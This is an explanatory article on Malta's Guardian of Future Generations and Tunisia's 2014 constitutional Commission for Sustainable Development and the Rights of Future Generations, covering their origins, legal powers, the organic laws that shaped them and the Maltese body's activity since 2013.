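# Malta's Guardian of Future Generations and Tunisia's Commission for Sustainable Development and the Rights of Future Generations

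## How Malta and Tunisia came to create bodies for future generations

Malta and Tunisia, two small states on the Mediterranean, each created a public body to speak for people not yet born. Malta's parliament created the Guardian of Future Generations by an ordinary law in 2012, and it still exists. It is a commission of five people, although the Maltese press often uses the name for the chairperson alone. Tunisia's constituent assembly wrote a Commission for Sustainable Development and the Rights of Future Generations (below, the Tunisian commission) into the constitution of January 2014, which a new constitution replaced in 2022. Such bodies are rare. The UN Secretary-General's *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013) named six countries that had one or had once had one: Canada, Finland, Hungary, Israel, New Zealand and Wales. It did not include Malta, whose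 law was then a year old.

People not yet born cannot vote, lobby a minister or sue, yet today's laws determine much of what they will inherit, from the public debt to the state of the groundwater. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, known as the Brundtland Commission after its chair, Gro Harlem Brundtland, described the result in a line that the United Nations report repeats: "we act as we do because we can get away with it". An office for future generations gives someone the job of objecting on their behalf before a decision is final.

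Lawyers and philosophers have long had difficulty with the idea that future generations have rights, because a right normally belongs to somebody. One argument is that people who do not exist cannot possess anything, including rights. The philosopher Derek Parfit added that a different policy today will bring different people into the world, so no particular person could later complain that the policy had made her worse off. The Secretary-General's report offers two replies: people may have duties even where nobody yet holds the matching right, and rights may belong to whole generations as groups. Emmanuel Agius (2018), in *A European Ombudsman for the Rights of Future Generations*, argues instead from the welfare state, in which a community owes help to its weaker members out of solidarity, whatever they have contributed. He counts the unborn among the weak. Tunisia put "rights" into the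 title of its commission, while Malta's legislators left the word out of their article on the Guardian and wrote of sustainable development.

The Government of Malta's *Sustainable Development Act* (2012) borrows the Brundtland definition, under which sustainable development "meets the needs of the present" and does so "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The Guardian's task is to safeguard sustainable development in both an inter-generational sense (between people living at different times) and an intra-generational one (among people living at the same time). These two aims often agree. Poverty tends to pass from parents to children, as the United Nations report points out, so relieving it now also helps the next generation. But the aims can also conflict, and a body responsible for both then has to choose between them. Cheap fuel, for example,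 helps a poor household this winter but adds to the emissions that its grandchildren will live with.

### Malta's proposal of 1992

The Maltese idea of a guardian came out of the Future Generations Programme, which Agius, a priest and academic, led at the University of Malta's Foundation for International Studies. From its start in 1987, the programme supported a "guardian" who would secure and monitor the rights of the unborn, according to *Future generations and international law* (Agius, Busuttil and colleagues, 1998). In 1992 the Foundation held an international conference in Malta, where participants unanimously approved a world declaration that included the idea.

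That same year Malta's foreign ministry took the idea of a guardian to the United Nations. Governments were preparing for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where they would adopt a declaration of principles on environment and development. Malta sent the preparatory committee a four-page paper dated 21 February 1992, in time for a working group that met in New York in early March. *Future generations must be heard*, a 2011 article by the Green politician Carmel Cacopardo, quotes the paper's main paragraph. Malta wanted the declaration to oblige states to admit an authorised person, the "Guardian", to any national or international forum likely to make a decision affecting future generations. The Guardian would have the right "to appear and make submissions on their behalf".

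The Guardian would have had a right to be heard, like an advocate before a court, but no vote or veto. It could have spoken in any forum, which on a plain reading includes a town planning board as well as a treaty conference. Malta said it proposed the office because recognising the interests of future generations in principle was not enough. In its paper, Malta argued that responsibility demands foresight, and that governments therefore had a duty to look for the risks that their economic and technological policies would pass on.

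Malta had some standing to propose a guardian for future generations. In 1967 its diplomats had started the campaign that led to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in 1988 they had put the protection of the climate "for present and future generations" before the General Assembly. Guido de Marco, the foreign minister in 1992, had also proposed a new role for the Trusteeship Council in September 1991, at the end of his term as president of the General Assembly. The Council was the UN organ that supervised dependent territories, few of which remained. De Marco (1999), in *A Renewed Trusteeship Council-Guardian of Future Generations*, recalls that he wanted it to hold the environment, the seabed, the climate and the rights of future generations in trust for humanity. Writers on Malta's record sometimes confuse this plan with the Rio paper. De Marco's plan would have made an existing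 UN organ a trustee, whereas the Rio paper proposed a spokesperson who could attend other bodies' meetings.

The Rio paper failed to secure a guardian in the declaration that governments adopted in June 1992. Under Principle 3 of the declaration, states are to fulfil the right to development so as to meet the needs of present and future generations equitably. Kevin Aquilina (1998), in *The relevance of UNCED to a guardian for future generations*, notes that the conference created no legal machinery for a guardian, and that international law did not even recognise future generations as its subjects. He accepts that Agenda 21, the action plan from the same conference, arguably gave effect to their right to inherit a healthy environment.

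In September 1994, Agius's programme brought international lawyers to Malta to work out how a guardian might operate in regional and international forums. Malta's environment ministry was among the organisers. According to Agius and colleagues, the participants readily endorsed the principle and mainly discussed what form the guardian should take. Some wanted to begin at the United Nations, while others thought that would be difficult and preferred to start at once through non-governmental organisations. The 1992 paper had also covered national forums, but Malta did not have a guardian in its own law until eighteen years after the 1994 meeting.

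### From a commission to the 2012 Act

Malta's first domestic body in this field was the National Commission for Sustainable Development. The government appointed it in 2002, according to NCSDS's *The Guardian of Future Generations*, a country profile from a directory of national sustainable development councils. Its large membership included ministers, one member of parliament from each side of the House, public agencies, local councils, business, academics, the media and voluntary groups. They were to advise on policy, identify trends that current plans would not reverse, and write a national strategy, which they finished in December 2006. Sammut's *Time to wake up* contrasts that date with Malta's early reputation as a pioneer on global environmental questions.

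Leo Brincat, the Labour opposition's spokesman on sustainable development, later told parliament that the government had dissolved the commission and shelved its report. The 2012 Act repeats several of the commission's functions almost word for word and assigns them to the "competent authority", the government office in charge of sustainable development policy. So this office, rather than the Guardian, took over most of the old commission's work.

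The Act grew out of a change to planning law. The Nationalist government of the day passed a statute that put planning and environmental protection under one authority, but it took sustainable development out of that statute and moved it to the Prime Minister's office. The Ministry for Sustainable Development, the Environment and Climate Change's *Sustainable Development Annual Report 2013* (2014) recounts that ministers justified the removal by promising a separate Act. The Parliament of Malta's *Act X of 2012* (2012), the record of the promised bill's passage, lists a first sitting on 20 October 2010 and no other until 15 February 2012.

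Cacopardo's article appeared during that gap. He wrote as spokesman of Alternattiva Demokratika, Malta's Green party, and wanted parliament to consider a guardian when it debated the bill. He argued mainly that Malta should apply at home what it had recommended to the world in 1992. He also pointed to Hungary, which already had a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations. Fourteen years later, Cacopardo (2025) wrote in *The Budget and Future Generations* that the Act had taken up his party's proposal.

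The order of events is consistent with that claim but does not prove it. The government had its own reason to remember the guardian, because Malta had proposed one at the first Rio summit. In *Address by the Head of Delegation of Malta*, the minister Mario de Marco (2012) reminded the Rio+20 conference of that proposal and, in the next sentence, mentioned the pending bill that would introduce a guardian at home. He spoke on 22 June 2012, less than two weeks before the bill's last sitting. The Greens were also quoting the 1992 paper, so the idea goes back to it either way.

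In parliament, the former Labour prime minister Alfred Sant called the bill "wrong" and said it should "be discarded", according to *Alfred Sant*, MaltaToday's report on the debate in February 2012. Sant allowed that a warden for future generations might be "sexy", but he could not see what executive powers the warden would have, and called the office "another pompous structure that is useless". Brincat's criticism was milder. He thought the law would be a "road to nowhere" without deadlines, indicators and targets, and complained that the bill looked stronger on paper than the structure it proposed.

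According to a report by the Ministry for Sustainable Development, the Environment and Climate Change, the opposition of the time agreed to the Act in principle. The minister responsible for the report was Brincat himself, who took office after Labour won the 2013 election. His own speech is consistent with agreement in principle, but Sant's is not, and the phrase probably describes the party's position better than it describes the debate. The bill had eight plenary sittings between February and May, went to committee on 3 July and had its last plenary sitting on 4 July. The Act is dated 10 July 2012, the day it was published.

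### Tunisia's constitution of 2014

A revolution led Tunisia to take up the subject. Protests that began on 17 December 2010 brought down the government on 14 January 2011, and that October voters elected a National Constituent Assembly to write a new constitution. Constitute, an online collection of the world's constitutions, provides the English text as *Tunisia 2014* (2014). In the preamble, the Assembly's members dedicate their work to freedom from tyranny and a break with "injustice, inequity, and corruption".

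One chapter provides for five independent constitutional bodies, public bodies that the government does not control and cannot abolish by an ordinary law. They deal with elections, broadcasting, human rights, sustainable development and future generations, and corruption. Some translators call the fourth an "Authority", after the French *Instance*. Article 125 gives all five legal personality and control of their own administration and finances. Parliament (the Assembly of the Representatives of the People) elects their members by a qualified majority and debates a yearly report from each.

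In the same article, the drafters gave their reason for having such bodies, which is to "act in support of democracy". The connection is clear for four of them, because a ruling party can use its control over vote counts, television, the treatment of citizens and public money to stay in power or enrich itself. The Tunisian commission fits less neatly, because the people it was to serve had not lived under the old government. It is based on a different passage of the preamble, in which the Assembly's members speak of a healthy environment, lasting natural resources and "bequeathing a secure life to future generations". Article 145 makes the preamble an integral part of the constitution.

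Article 42, on culture, also mentions future generations, but English translations of it differ. In the text that Constitute publishes, the state has a duty to protect cultural heritage and "guarantees it for future generations". In *The New Tunisian Constitution*, a 2017 analysis from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, the state guarantees "the right of future generations to it". The analysis treats this as the only right that the constitution guarantees outright to future generations. The articles on water and on a healthy environment, where one might sooner expect to find future generations, do not mention them, though *The New Tunisian Constitution* argues that courts and legislators should read every right in the constitution in the light of the preamble.

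Some of this thinking predated the revolution. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Tunisian officials had considered an environmental code since 2005 and began work on it in earnest in 2010. Ministry experts submitted a draft at the end of 2013, just before the Assembly finished the constitution, and it was to affirm the rights of future generations explicitly. The foundation's analysis cites a 1997 UNESCO declaration as the best model for relations between present and future people. That declaration also has a connection to Malta, as Agius and colleagues report a proposal to hold the concluding meeting on its text there. This links the ideas in the two countries but is not evidence that Tunisia's drafters had the Maltese precedent in mind.

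### An ordinary law and a constitution

Malta's Guardian was created by an ordinary law, which a parliamentary majority can amend or repeal. In 2019, parliament amended the article that creates the Guardian. Article 129 of Tunisia's constitution had much stronger formal protection. Only the president or a third of the Assembly could propose an amendment, the Constitutional Court had to check that it did not affect any unamendable provision, and two-thirds of all members had to vote for it.

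The Maltese law, however, fixed who would sit on the Guardian and who would appoint them, so ministers could fill the seats without further action by parliament. Tunisia's drafters left their commission's composition and method of election to a later law, and nobody could take a seat until the Assembly passed it. It had to be an organic law, the category that the constitution reserves for matters such as elections, the courts and the constitutional bodies. An ordinary law needed a majority of the members present, and that majority had to be at least a third of the Assembly. An organic law needed an absolute majority of all members, or three-fifths if the president sent it back, and could not pass until fifteen days after the bill reached committee.

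## What each body was empowered to do

Malta's parliament gave the Guardian ten tasks but required almost no one to respond to it. Tunisia's drafters required the authorities to consult the commission on a wide range of bills, though its advice was not binding.

### Appointment, tenure and money

The Prime Minister appoints the Guardian's chairperson, and the minister responsible for sustainable development appoints the other four members. Under article 8 of the Sustainable Development Act, each of the four must know a different field: the voluntary sector, business and the economy, social and community affairs, or the environment. Before filling the business and social seats, the minister must consult the Malta Council for Economic and Social Development, an advisory body in which the government meets employers and unions, but need not follow its advice. Parliament has no say in any of the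 five appointments, and voluntary organisations do not choose the member who must know their sector.

The Act sets no fixed term for these members and lists no grounds for dismissing them. It therefore does not protect members who criticise the government from losing their seats, which gives those who want to stay a reason to be careful.

Malta's Parliament last changed the Guardian's membership through the *Sustainable Development (Amendment) Act 2019*, which the House passed on 29 January and the President signed three days later. The amendment added a fifth member, with knowledge of the environment, and reworded the voluntary-sector seat so that its holder needs only experience of that sector. It also let the minister appoint the deputy chairperson of the Sustainable Development Network, a separate body of senior civil servants and appointed outsiders under the same Act. It did not change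 the Guardian's tasks or add a term of office. The Maltese government's legislation website marks the text of 1 February 2019 as no longer the latest version, but the marginal note to article 8 in the consolidated Act still lists only the 2019 amendment, so the newer version may differ only in its references to other statutes.

In Tunisia, parliament had the power to appoint members by a qualified majority. The governing parties would normally have needed some opposition votes, which makes it harder to pack a body with loyalists but also lets a large minority block every candidate. Under article 129 of the 2014 constitution, in Constitute's English text, members of the Tunisian commission would serve a single six-year term. Because they could not be reappointed, they would have had less reason than a Maltese member to please those who appointed them.

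Article 129, which covered the Tunisian commission, was weaker than neighbouring articles in two respects. The constitution required a third of the members of the bodies on elections, broadcasting and corruption to be replaced every two years, so that no single parliament would choose them all, but it set no such rotation for the commission. The commission's members also needed only "competence and integrity", whereas members of the other four bodies had to be independent and impartial (or "neutral") as well. The constitution did not list grounds for removing anyone and left the procedures for holding members to account to be set by a later law.

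The Maltese Act has no article on a budget, staff or premises for the Guardian, and nothing in it makes the Guardian a legal person that could employ people or sign contracts in its own name. The Guardian must meet at least once a quarter. Article 8 allows the permanent secretary for sustainable development and the head of the government's Strategic Policy Secretariat to attend these meetings as observers without a vote.

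Article 125 provided for the Tunisian commission's financial independence, but did not guarantee it any particular sum or specify how it would obtain one. Officials were still working out what financial independence meant almost six years later, when the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, brought Tunisia's independent bodies together in Tunis on 17 December 2019 to discuss it. According to the Venice Commission's *Budget and financial autonomy of the independent bodies* (2019), they considered what kind of budgets these bodies had and how to prepare and adopt them under a new budget law.

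### The Guardian's ten tasks

Six of the ten tasks that article 8 gives the Guardian need no legal power, and any well-run charity could do them. These are to promote sustainable development in policy-making and legislation, spread its principles through society, bring its concepts into the private sector, encourage voluntary organisations to take part, build a scientific research network, and consider policy requests from the public.

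The other four are closer to powers. The Guardian may "develop audits" of areas or sectors that contribute to sustainable development, and may propose goals and actions to government entities. It may ask any of them to provide or collect data "about any topic that could have a bearing on sustainable development", which covers almost anything a government does. It may also "direct the focus of the competent authority to safeguard future generations".

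The Guardian can request data, but the public administration has no express duty to supply them. Under article 7, the administration "shall respond to any request from the competent authority" for information or other input. Courts often treat it as deliberate when parliament writes an express duty for one body and omits it for another in the next article, though a lawyer for the Guardian could argue that a right to request data is pointless unless it implies a duty to supply them. The Guardian also has no right to inspect files or premises for its audits, and ministries can leave its proposals unanswered. Each department must describe in its annual report how it has responded to the competent authority's directives, but need not mention the Guardian's proposals.

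The Guardian can try to persuade the competent authority to put its questions to a ministry. The Act then requires the ministry to send a consolidated reply through its permanent secretary, "reflecting the approved position of the Ministry". The Guardian would learn the official position, but perhaps little about the disagreements behind it. The competent authority can also question the head of an agency or a ministry's policy director directly, which might produce more useful answers.

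Article 12 obliges the competent authority to act on any policy direction from the Prime Minister, but the Act contains no similar obligation to act on the Guardian's wishes. This weakens the Guardian's power to direct the authority's focus, which otherwise looks like the strongest of the ten. If the Guardian and the Prime Minister disagreed about public borrowing, for example, the authority would have to follow the Prime Minister. By default the authority is the Prime Minister's office, so the Guardian would be trying to direct the staff of the person who appointed its chairperson.

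Only one provision, article 10, obliges outside bodies to do anything for the Guardian. It requires the Malta Council for Science and Technology, and the economic and social council that the minister consults on appointments, to propose initiatives in particular sectors to the Guardian. The competent authority should then give those initiatives priority. This could help the Guardian, but the duty falls on two advisory councils, not on the ministries that spend the money.

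The Act also does not require ministers to consult the Guardian on bills, although the Guardian may comment on them as part of its advocacy. The Guardian has no annual report of its own. The competent authority writes the one that article 14 requires, the minister may specify some of its contents, and the House of Representatives debates it. If the Guardian had spent the year objecting to government policy, members of parliament might not learn of it from this report. The Act largely supports Alfred Sant's complaint in 2012 that he could not see what executive powers the office would have. Some improvements would not need a new Act. The minister can make regulations to implement the existing one, and these might be enough to set deadlines for replying to the Guardian.

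### Tunisia's duty to consult

Article 129 required the authorities to consult the Tunisian commission on draft laws related to "economic, social and environmental issues" and on development plans, a requirement that the Maltese Act lacks. The commission could also give its opinion on other matters within its field. Article 125 required all state institutions to facilitate its work, which gave it at least an argument for obtaining documents.

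Tunisia's commission was the weakest of the country's five constitutional bodies because it could only advise. The elections and broadcasting commissions could make regulations in their own fields, and the human rights and anti-corruption commissions could investigate cases and refer them to the competent authorities.

An earlier draft of Tunisia's constitution would have given the commission's advice more weight. The constituent assembly issued the draft on 14 December 2012, and the United Nations Development Programme translated it as *Draft Constitution of the Republic of Tunisia* (2012). Article 130 of that draft also made consultation compulsory, but it added that the commission's opinions "shall be published", together with the legislature's justification for not adopting them. Parliament could still have rejected an opinion, but anyone, including a later parliament, could have judged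 its reasons.

The drafters had dropped this requirement by January 2014, which gave the commission's opinions less force. They also dropped a sentence that gave the commission oversight of the state's general economic, social and environmental policies, with the aim of sustainable development that "can guarantee the rights of future generations". As a result, future generations appear in the final article 129 only as part of the commission's name. A separate provision of the 2012 draft, under which each person was "entitled to sustainable development", disappeared too. However, the final text gave members more security by adding a term of office and a requirement that they be elected by a qualified majority.

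### The organic laws of 2018 and 2019

Two organic laws were to fill in what the constitution had left open. The first was Organic Law 47 of August 2018, which set common rules for all five bodies on organisation, budgets and accounts, transparency and accountability. The second was to deal with the Tunisian commission alone, and the government's bill for it became bill 69 of 2018. Afef Hammami Marrakchi and Néji Baccouche (2019), two jurists at the law faculty in Sfax, examined the bill in *A Reading of the Draft Organic Law on the Commission for Sustainable Development and the Rights of Future Generations*, an Arabic paper for a parliamentary hearing on 1 February 2019. (They date the first law to 2017, apparently by mistake.)

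The bill divided the commission into a three-member council, a forum of about a hundred people and an administrative staff. The forum was to debate each question and adopt opinions by an absolute majority. It had two months to respond to a bill and three months for other documents, such as a development plan. The commission could also issue opinions on its own initiative and propose reforms to the government, parliament and the council representing local authorities.

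Hammami Marrakchi and Baccouche thought the council far too small. The other constitutional bodies had nine members each, and they thought a council of three suggested that the government regarded this one as secondary. The bill called for members with experience in law, economics, or the social or human sciences, four fields for three seats, and did not provide for a biologist, an engineer or a climate specialist. The chair had a casting vote, and so would decide alone if one member abstained and the other disagreed with the chair. The same could happen for months if a seat fell vacant and parliament was slow to fill it. They proposed nine members, at least a third of them from outside the capital.

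Hammami Marrakchi and Baccouche considered the forum too large for the work the bill gave it. Its hundred members would meet too rarely to deal with a stream of bills within two months, and each would receive an attendance allowance. Five of the bill's fifteen pages covered the forum, while the provisions on the commission's actual role were brief. They wanted to keep the forum for studies and debate, with three unpaid meetings a year, and let the council adopt the opinions. This seems right for speed, but the opinions would draw on a narrower range of interests, because the forum was to represent more interests than any other part of the commission.

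Another dispute arose because article 129 did not mention impartiality. The government pointed out in its explanatory note that the constitution did not require members of this commission to be neutral. The bill did not require it either, although the members' oath included a promise of neutrality. The two jurists replied that people could hardly judge government policy independently and honestly without being neutral between parties, including environmental ones. They also found that the bill required equal numbers of women and men on the council only "whenever possible", whereas the 2018 law on common rules had no such exception.

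The most difficult question was which bills the commission should be consulted on. Hammami Marrakchi and Baccouche observed that "economic, social and environmental" describes nearly all legislation, and feared that the commission would have too many bills to review. They proposed limiting compulsory consultation to bills directly connected to sustainable development and the rights of future generations. They also proposed letting a parliamentary committee consult the commission directly, because a bill's sponsor could otherwise avoid consultation by deciding that the bill had no such connection. Article 129 contained no such limit, so an organic law that narrowed the constitutional duty would itself have been open to challenge, although it would have given the commission more time for each opinion.

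The jurists were not wholly consistent about the constitution. They objected that article 125 let parliament regulate the bodies' composition and organisation but not their powers, which the constitution had already fixed. Yet they wanted the commission to have the power to demand reports from ministries, local authorities and public companies, which article 129 did not mention. The duty of state institutions to facilitate the commission's work is probably the best defence of that proposal. The jurists also wanted the law to define "sustainable development" and "the rights of future generations", because they feared that these would otherwise remain slogans without legal consequences. They preferred "rights" to the bill's term, "aspirations", since nobody can know what people not yet born will aspire to.

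A Tunisian minister and the president of a parliamentary committee also sought advice from abroad, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on draft law on Sustainable Development* (2019). The Venice Commission adopted its *Opinion on the Draft Organic Law on the Authority for Sustainable Development* (2019) at its session of 21 and 22 June. The law came out in July, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Monitoring the Implementation of the Tunisian Constitution*, so legislators had a few weeks at most to act on the advice. Afef Hammami Marrakchi and Wahid Ferchichi (2021) list it as Organic Law 60 of 2019 in their Arabic survey, *Ten Years of Environmental Legislation in Tunisia*. The council of three, the forum of a hundred and the deadlines come from the bill and may not be in the law that parliament adopted.

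Even the rules common to all of Tunisia's independent bodies were still unsettled in June 2019. That month, the minister for relations with these bodies asked the Venice Commission for a further opinion, on amendments to their framework law (*Opinion on the Draft amendments to the framework law*, 2019).

### A pension bill in both systems

Suppose a government wants to raise state pensions by a tenth next year and borrow to pay for it. Today's pensioners would gain, and people who are now children or not yet born would repay the debt. The table shows how each system would handle such a bill under the current Maltese Act and the Tunisian constitution of 2014.

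| Stage | The Guardian in Malta | The Tunisian commission |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry works out its policy | The ministry need not tell the Guardian. | The ministry need not consult the commission until there is a draft law. |
| The body asks for forecasts of the debt | The ministry may ignore the request. | State institutions must facilitate the commission's work, but the constitution sets no deadline or penalty. |
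| The government completes the bill | The government may ignore the Guardian. | The authorities must consult the commission, because the bill is economic and social. |
| The body objects to the borrowing | The ministry may ignore the objection. | The government may ignore the opinion once it has asked for it. |
| Parliament debates and votes | Parliament need not hear the Guardian. | Parliament need not follow the opinion or give reasons for rejecting it. |
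| The year ends | The competent authority reports to parliament and need not mention the objection. | The commission reports to parliament, which must debate the report in a plenary session. |

The law does not guarantee the Guardian a hearing at any stage, but the Guardian could still challenge the pension bill. Nothing in the Act stops its chairperson from criticising the borrowing in public, though the Prime Minister could respond by appointing a different chairperson. The Guardian could also try to persuade the competent authority to require the forecasts from the ministry, but the Prime Minister could prevent this with a policy direction.

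Tunisia's government might have been able to avoid consulting the commission on a bill, such as a pension increase, by asking ten friendly members of parliament to propose it. Article 62 of the constitution distinguished between "draft laws" submitted by the president or the head of government and "legislative propositions" submitted by ten or more members, and the duty to consult in article 129 mentioned only draft laws. But the English text uses "draft laws" more broadly elsewhere, so a court might not have accepted the distinction.

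If the government had skipped the consultation, the commission could not have gone to the Constitutional Court. Only the president, the head of government or thirty members of parliament could challenge a bill there, and they had to do so within seven days of parliament passing it. Later, someone in a lawsuit could have argued that the pension law was unconstitutional, and the judge could have referred the question to the court. The argument would have been a good one because the constitution required the consultation, but the court could not hear it until parliament appointed the court's members, which it had still not done by 30 September 2019, according to Democracy Reporting International.

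The 2012 draft would have changed what happened after the commission objected. To pass the pension bill anyway, parliament would have had to publish its reasons, perhaps a forecast that the economy would grow faster than the debt. The children who were to repay the loan could have looked up that forecast twenty years later.

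## What Malta's Guardian has done since 2012

Four people have chaired the Guardian since 2013, and two of them resigned. Most of its recorded work consists of meetings and conferences. It also sent one set of questions to the ministries, in 2014, and ran one long research project, on public spaces in three towns.

The main record of this work is a series of annual reports, which the competent authority must send to the minister within three months of the end of each financial year. The Government of Malta's *Annual Reports* page lists one for every year from 2013 to 2025. The officials who write them belong to the ministry that the Guardian has to persuade, so the reports are more reliable as evidence of events than of disagreements. Some also came out too late to be much use to parliament. The Government of Malta's *Sustainable Development Annual Report 2018* (2019) describes a reorganisation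 of January 2020, so it must have appeared at least nine months after the deadline.

In *Policy Coherence and Impact Measurement for Sustainable Development*, Social Watch, an international network of citizens' groups, found "no readily available information or reports" on what the Guardian had done. This is slightly too harsh, because the annual reports usually include a sentence or two about the Guardian. These rarely give more than the date and subject of an event, and they don't record what the Guardian advised or whether anyone took the advice.

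### The first commission and its resignation

The Ministry for Sustainable Development, the Environment and Climate Change became the competent authority in June 2013. It wrote that the Guardian was "re-appointed" after the change of government that March, which suggests that the previous government had already chosen a commission. If so, that commission had little time to do anything. The ministry treated 2013 as the first effective year of the Act.

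Michael Zammit Cutajar, a former head of the UN climate secretariat, chaired the 2013 commission. The other members were Michael C. Bonello, a former governor of Malta's central bank, Simone Mizzi and Roberta Lepre. Three officials sat with the four members as observers: the permanent secretary, the head of the competent authority and a representative of the Prime Minister's office.

Leo Brincat, the minister, met the Guardian and the Sustainable Development Network on 10 July 2013, exactly a year after the Act was published. The two bodies held two joint meetings that year, mainly to work out what each was for. In September they heard a presentation on European Union funds and Malta's 2017 EU presidency. By the end of the year they had suggested themes to work on, and the ministry expected a decision early in 2014.

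The government's budget for 2014 was the first to set aside money for sustainable development, but this was for revising the national strategy, which was the ministry's job.

The ministry's *Sustainable Development Annual Report 2014* (2015) suggests that the Guardian made slow progress. When the two bodies met Brincat again on 31 January, they still had questions about their roles. They held only one joint meeting in 2014, and its agenda included the resources they needed to function.

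That summer, however, the Guardian carried out the inquiry that comes closest to what the Act's drafters seem to have had in mind. It wrote to the focal points, the officials responsible for sustainable development in each ministry, and asked about three things:

- **Public finances.** It wanted to know which policies ministries were considering, planning or carrying out on health, pensions, education, social benefits and the fiscal framework. It would then assess whether these were "financially sustainable solutions likely to safeguard the interests of Malta's future generations".
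- **Gender policy.** It asked what ministries were doing to take account of gender in all their work.
- **Accountability.** It asked how ministries, and the individual officials who worked on policy, answered for their duties under a 2012 government circular on gender.

The first question was about fairness between generations and the other two were about fairness among the living, so the inquiry covered both parts of the Guardian's task. The Guardian sent its questions through the permanent secretary's office, which was sensible because ministries find it harder to ignore a request from the competent authority. In its account of the inquiry, the ministry lists the questions but none of the answers. It says the Guardian wanted the information to raise awareness, a modest aim given that the inquiry could have been the first stage of an audit.

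The whole commission resigned in 2015 over its lack of resources. It was meant to advise the ministry from outside, but it had no budget in law and, by its own account, too little support to continue. The government was willing to pay for sustainable development work in general. Late in 2014, the ministry had obtained approval for a new Sustainable Development Directorate, with its own director and new posts within the ministry.

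### The gap in 2016 and Maurice Mizzi's commission

The Guardian "did not function" in 2016, according to the ministry's *Sustainable Development Annual Report 2016* (2017). The Network met twice that year, but its chairman resigned in April and it did not meet again. For most of the year, neither of the boards created by the Act was working. The ministry still described Malta in the report as one of the few countries with legislation of this kind.

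Many issues were relevant to a guardian's work. The national strategy for sustainable development expired in 2016, and the ministry had to replace it. The government was also raising the contribution period for a full pension from forty to forty-one years for people born after 1968. It justified the change as a way to balance contributions and benefits "across generations". Younger workers would pay for longer, but the pension system would be more likely to survive until they retired. Whether this division was fair is the kind of question the first commission had asked about in 2014.

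The government appointed a new four-member commission in December 2016, chaired by the businessman Maurice Mizzi. The Guardian met eight times in 2017, twice as often as the Act requires, and discussed measures in various policy areas, according to the Ministry for the Environment, Sustainable Development and Climate Change's *Sustainable Development Annual Report 2017* (2018). The ministry did not record any conclusions from these discussions.

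On 31 May 2018 the Guardian held a conference on social change in Malta, as part of a week of events organised by the ministry. It covered vulnerable groups, mental health and migration. These subjects all affect the next generation, but the Government of Malta described the conference as meant to raise awareness of present conditions.

Mizzi was also chairman of a business group with construction interests, and he praised Malta's building boom. Construction can help meet people's present need for homes and jobs, but Malta is small and densely populated, and later generations will find it difficult to recover land that has been built on. Because his group could profit from construction, Mizzi was badly placed to persuade anyone that he had weighed present and future interests fairly.

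In an April 2019 interview, Mizzi said that the Guardian had new funds and staff, and he pointed to two conferences, one of them presumably the May 2018 event. He named poverty as his first priority. When asked how many audits the Guardian had done, he did not give a figure. His answers suggest that money was no longer the only obstacle, since a commission with staff could have tried at least one small audit.

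The ministry's directorate was meanwhile preparing a national strategy to 2050. Between February and June 2019 it held five conferences on the strategy, with a total of 386 participants, according to the Office of the Prime Minister's *Sustainable Development Annual Report* (2020). In describing this consultation, the office credits the directorate and does not mention the Guardian.

Mizzi resigned later in 2019 after making anti-Muslim remarks, so the Prime Minister did not have to test his power to remove a chairperson.

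### Harry Vassallo and the pandemic

The Prime Minister then appointed Harry Vassallo, a lawyer, on the recommendation of the environment minister, José Herrera (The Malta Independent, *Harry Vassallo named Guardian of Future Generations*, 6 December 2019). Vassallo had helped to found Alternattiva Demokratika, the Green party that had campaigned for a guardian, and led it from 1999 to 2008. He had since worked for Malta's EU commissioner and its mission to the EU. A Labour Prime Minister had chosen the former leader of a rival party, so the government's control over appointments does not always produce a party loyalist.

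Responsibility for sustainable development moved from Herrera's ministry to the Prime Minister's office in January 2020, then to a ministry for energy and enterprise, and then to one that also covered the environment. Vassallo therefore had to persuade three ministers in turn: Herrera, Carmelo Abela and Miriam Dalli.

After Vassallo's appointment, the Guardian held a conference in each of the next two years. The first took place online on 27 November 2020 and covered social, economic and environmental problems that had followed the pandemic, according to the Government of Malta's *Sustainable Development Annual Report 2020*. The second, "Malta's Demographic Challenge", took place on 3 December 2021 and covered migration, ageing and falling fertility. This subject is central to a guardian's work because, if each generation is smaller than the last, fewer workers have to pay for more pensioners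 unless migration or higher productivity makes up the difference. The Government of Malta's *Sustainable Development Annual Report 2021* lists the conference's topics but no proposals.

The Government of Malta's *Sustainable Development Annual Report 2022* and its report for 2023 do not mention the Guardian among the year's events and schemes, where earlier reports had recorded its conferences. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because a commission can meet and write letters without holding an event. The ministry published what it spent on some other schemes in 2022, including €50,000 for voluntary organisations and €5,000 to support a group of young "champions" of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but its descriptions of the Guardian's work include no comparable figure.

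### Rachael Scicluna and the three towns

Rachael Marie Scicluna, an anthropologist, was chairing the Guardian by 2024. Its strategy for 2023 to 2026 is more specific than anything in the earlier commissions' annual reports. According to its website, the Guardian bases the strategy mainly on the UN's eleventh Sustainable Development Goal, which concerns cities and communities. The strategy's four priorities are reusing existing buildings and sites, designing public places with the people who use them, building communities, and making towns safer.

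The strategy includes future generations in its vision of wellbeing for everyone in Malta and Gozo. But the groups it names most often are alive now: children, older people, women, LGBTIQ+ people, migrants, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities. The commission also seems to have adapted some of its statement of values from another organisation. In one passage it promises respect "within MFWS", which probably stands for the Malta Foundation for the Wellbeing of Society.

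The Guardian's main project under this strategy concerns public spaces in Żurrieq, Safi and Kirkop, three neighbouring towns in southern Malta. It launched the project in 2024 with the ministry and the Gabriel Caruana Foundation, an arts organisation. In the last quarter of that year it planned the work with the three local councils, according to the Government of Malta's annual report for 2024. More than 200 people of different ages then took part in research on how residents saw their streets and natural surroundings.

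The researchers used art as well as discussion. Residents helped produce photographs, posters, illustrations and clay work for a touring exhibition about safer and greener public spaces, with a particular focus on children and young people. At a workshop afterwards, contributors shared what they had learned. The Guardian then published a policy document that it says contains "clear, actionable recommendations". Its website does not list the recommendations or mention any government response, so it is hard to tell whether the project has changed any planning decisions.

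There is a good argument that such work serves future generations, since a square or a road may last for many decades and be used by people not yet born. The method's weakness is that only living people can take part. Residents may ask for shade, benches and safer crossings that their grandchildren will also enjoy, but they have less reason to point out costs that will fall due after their deaths. In Malta, it is the Guardian's job to point out those costs.

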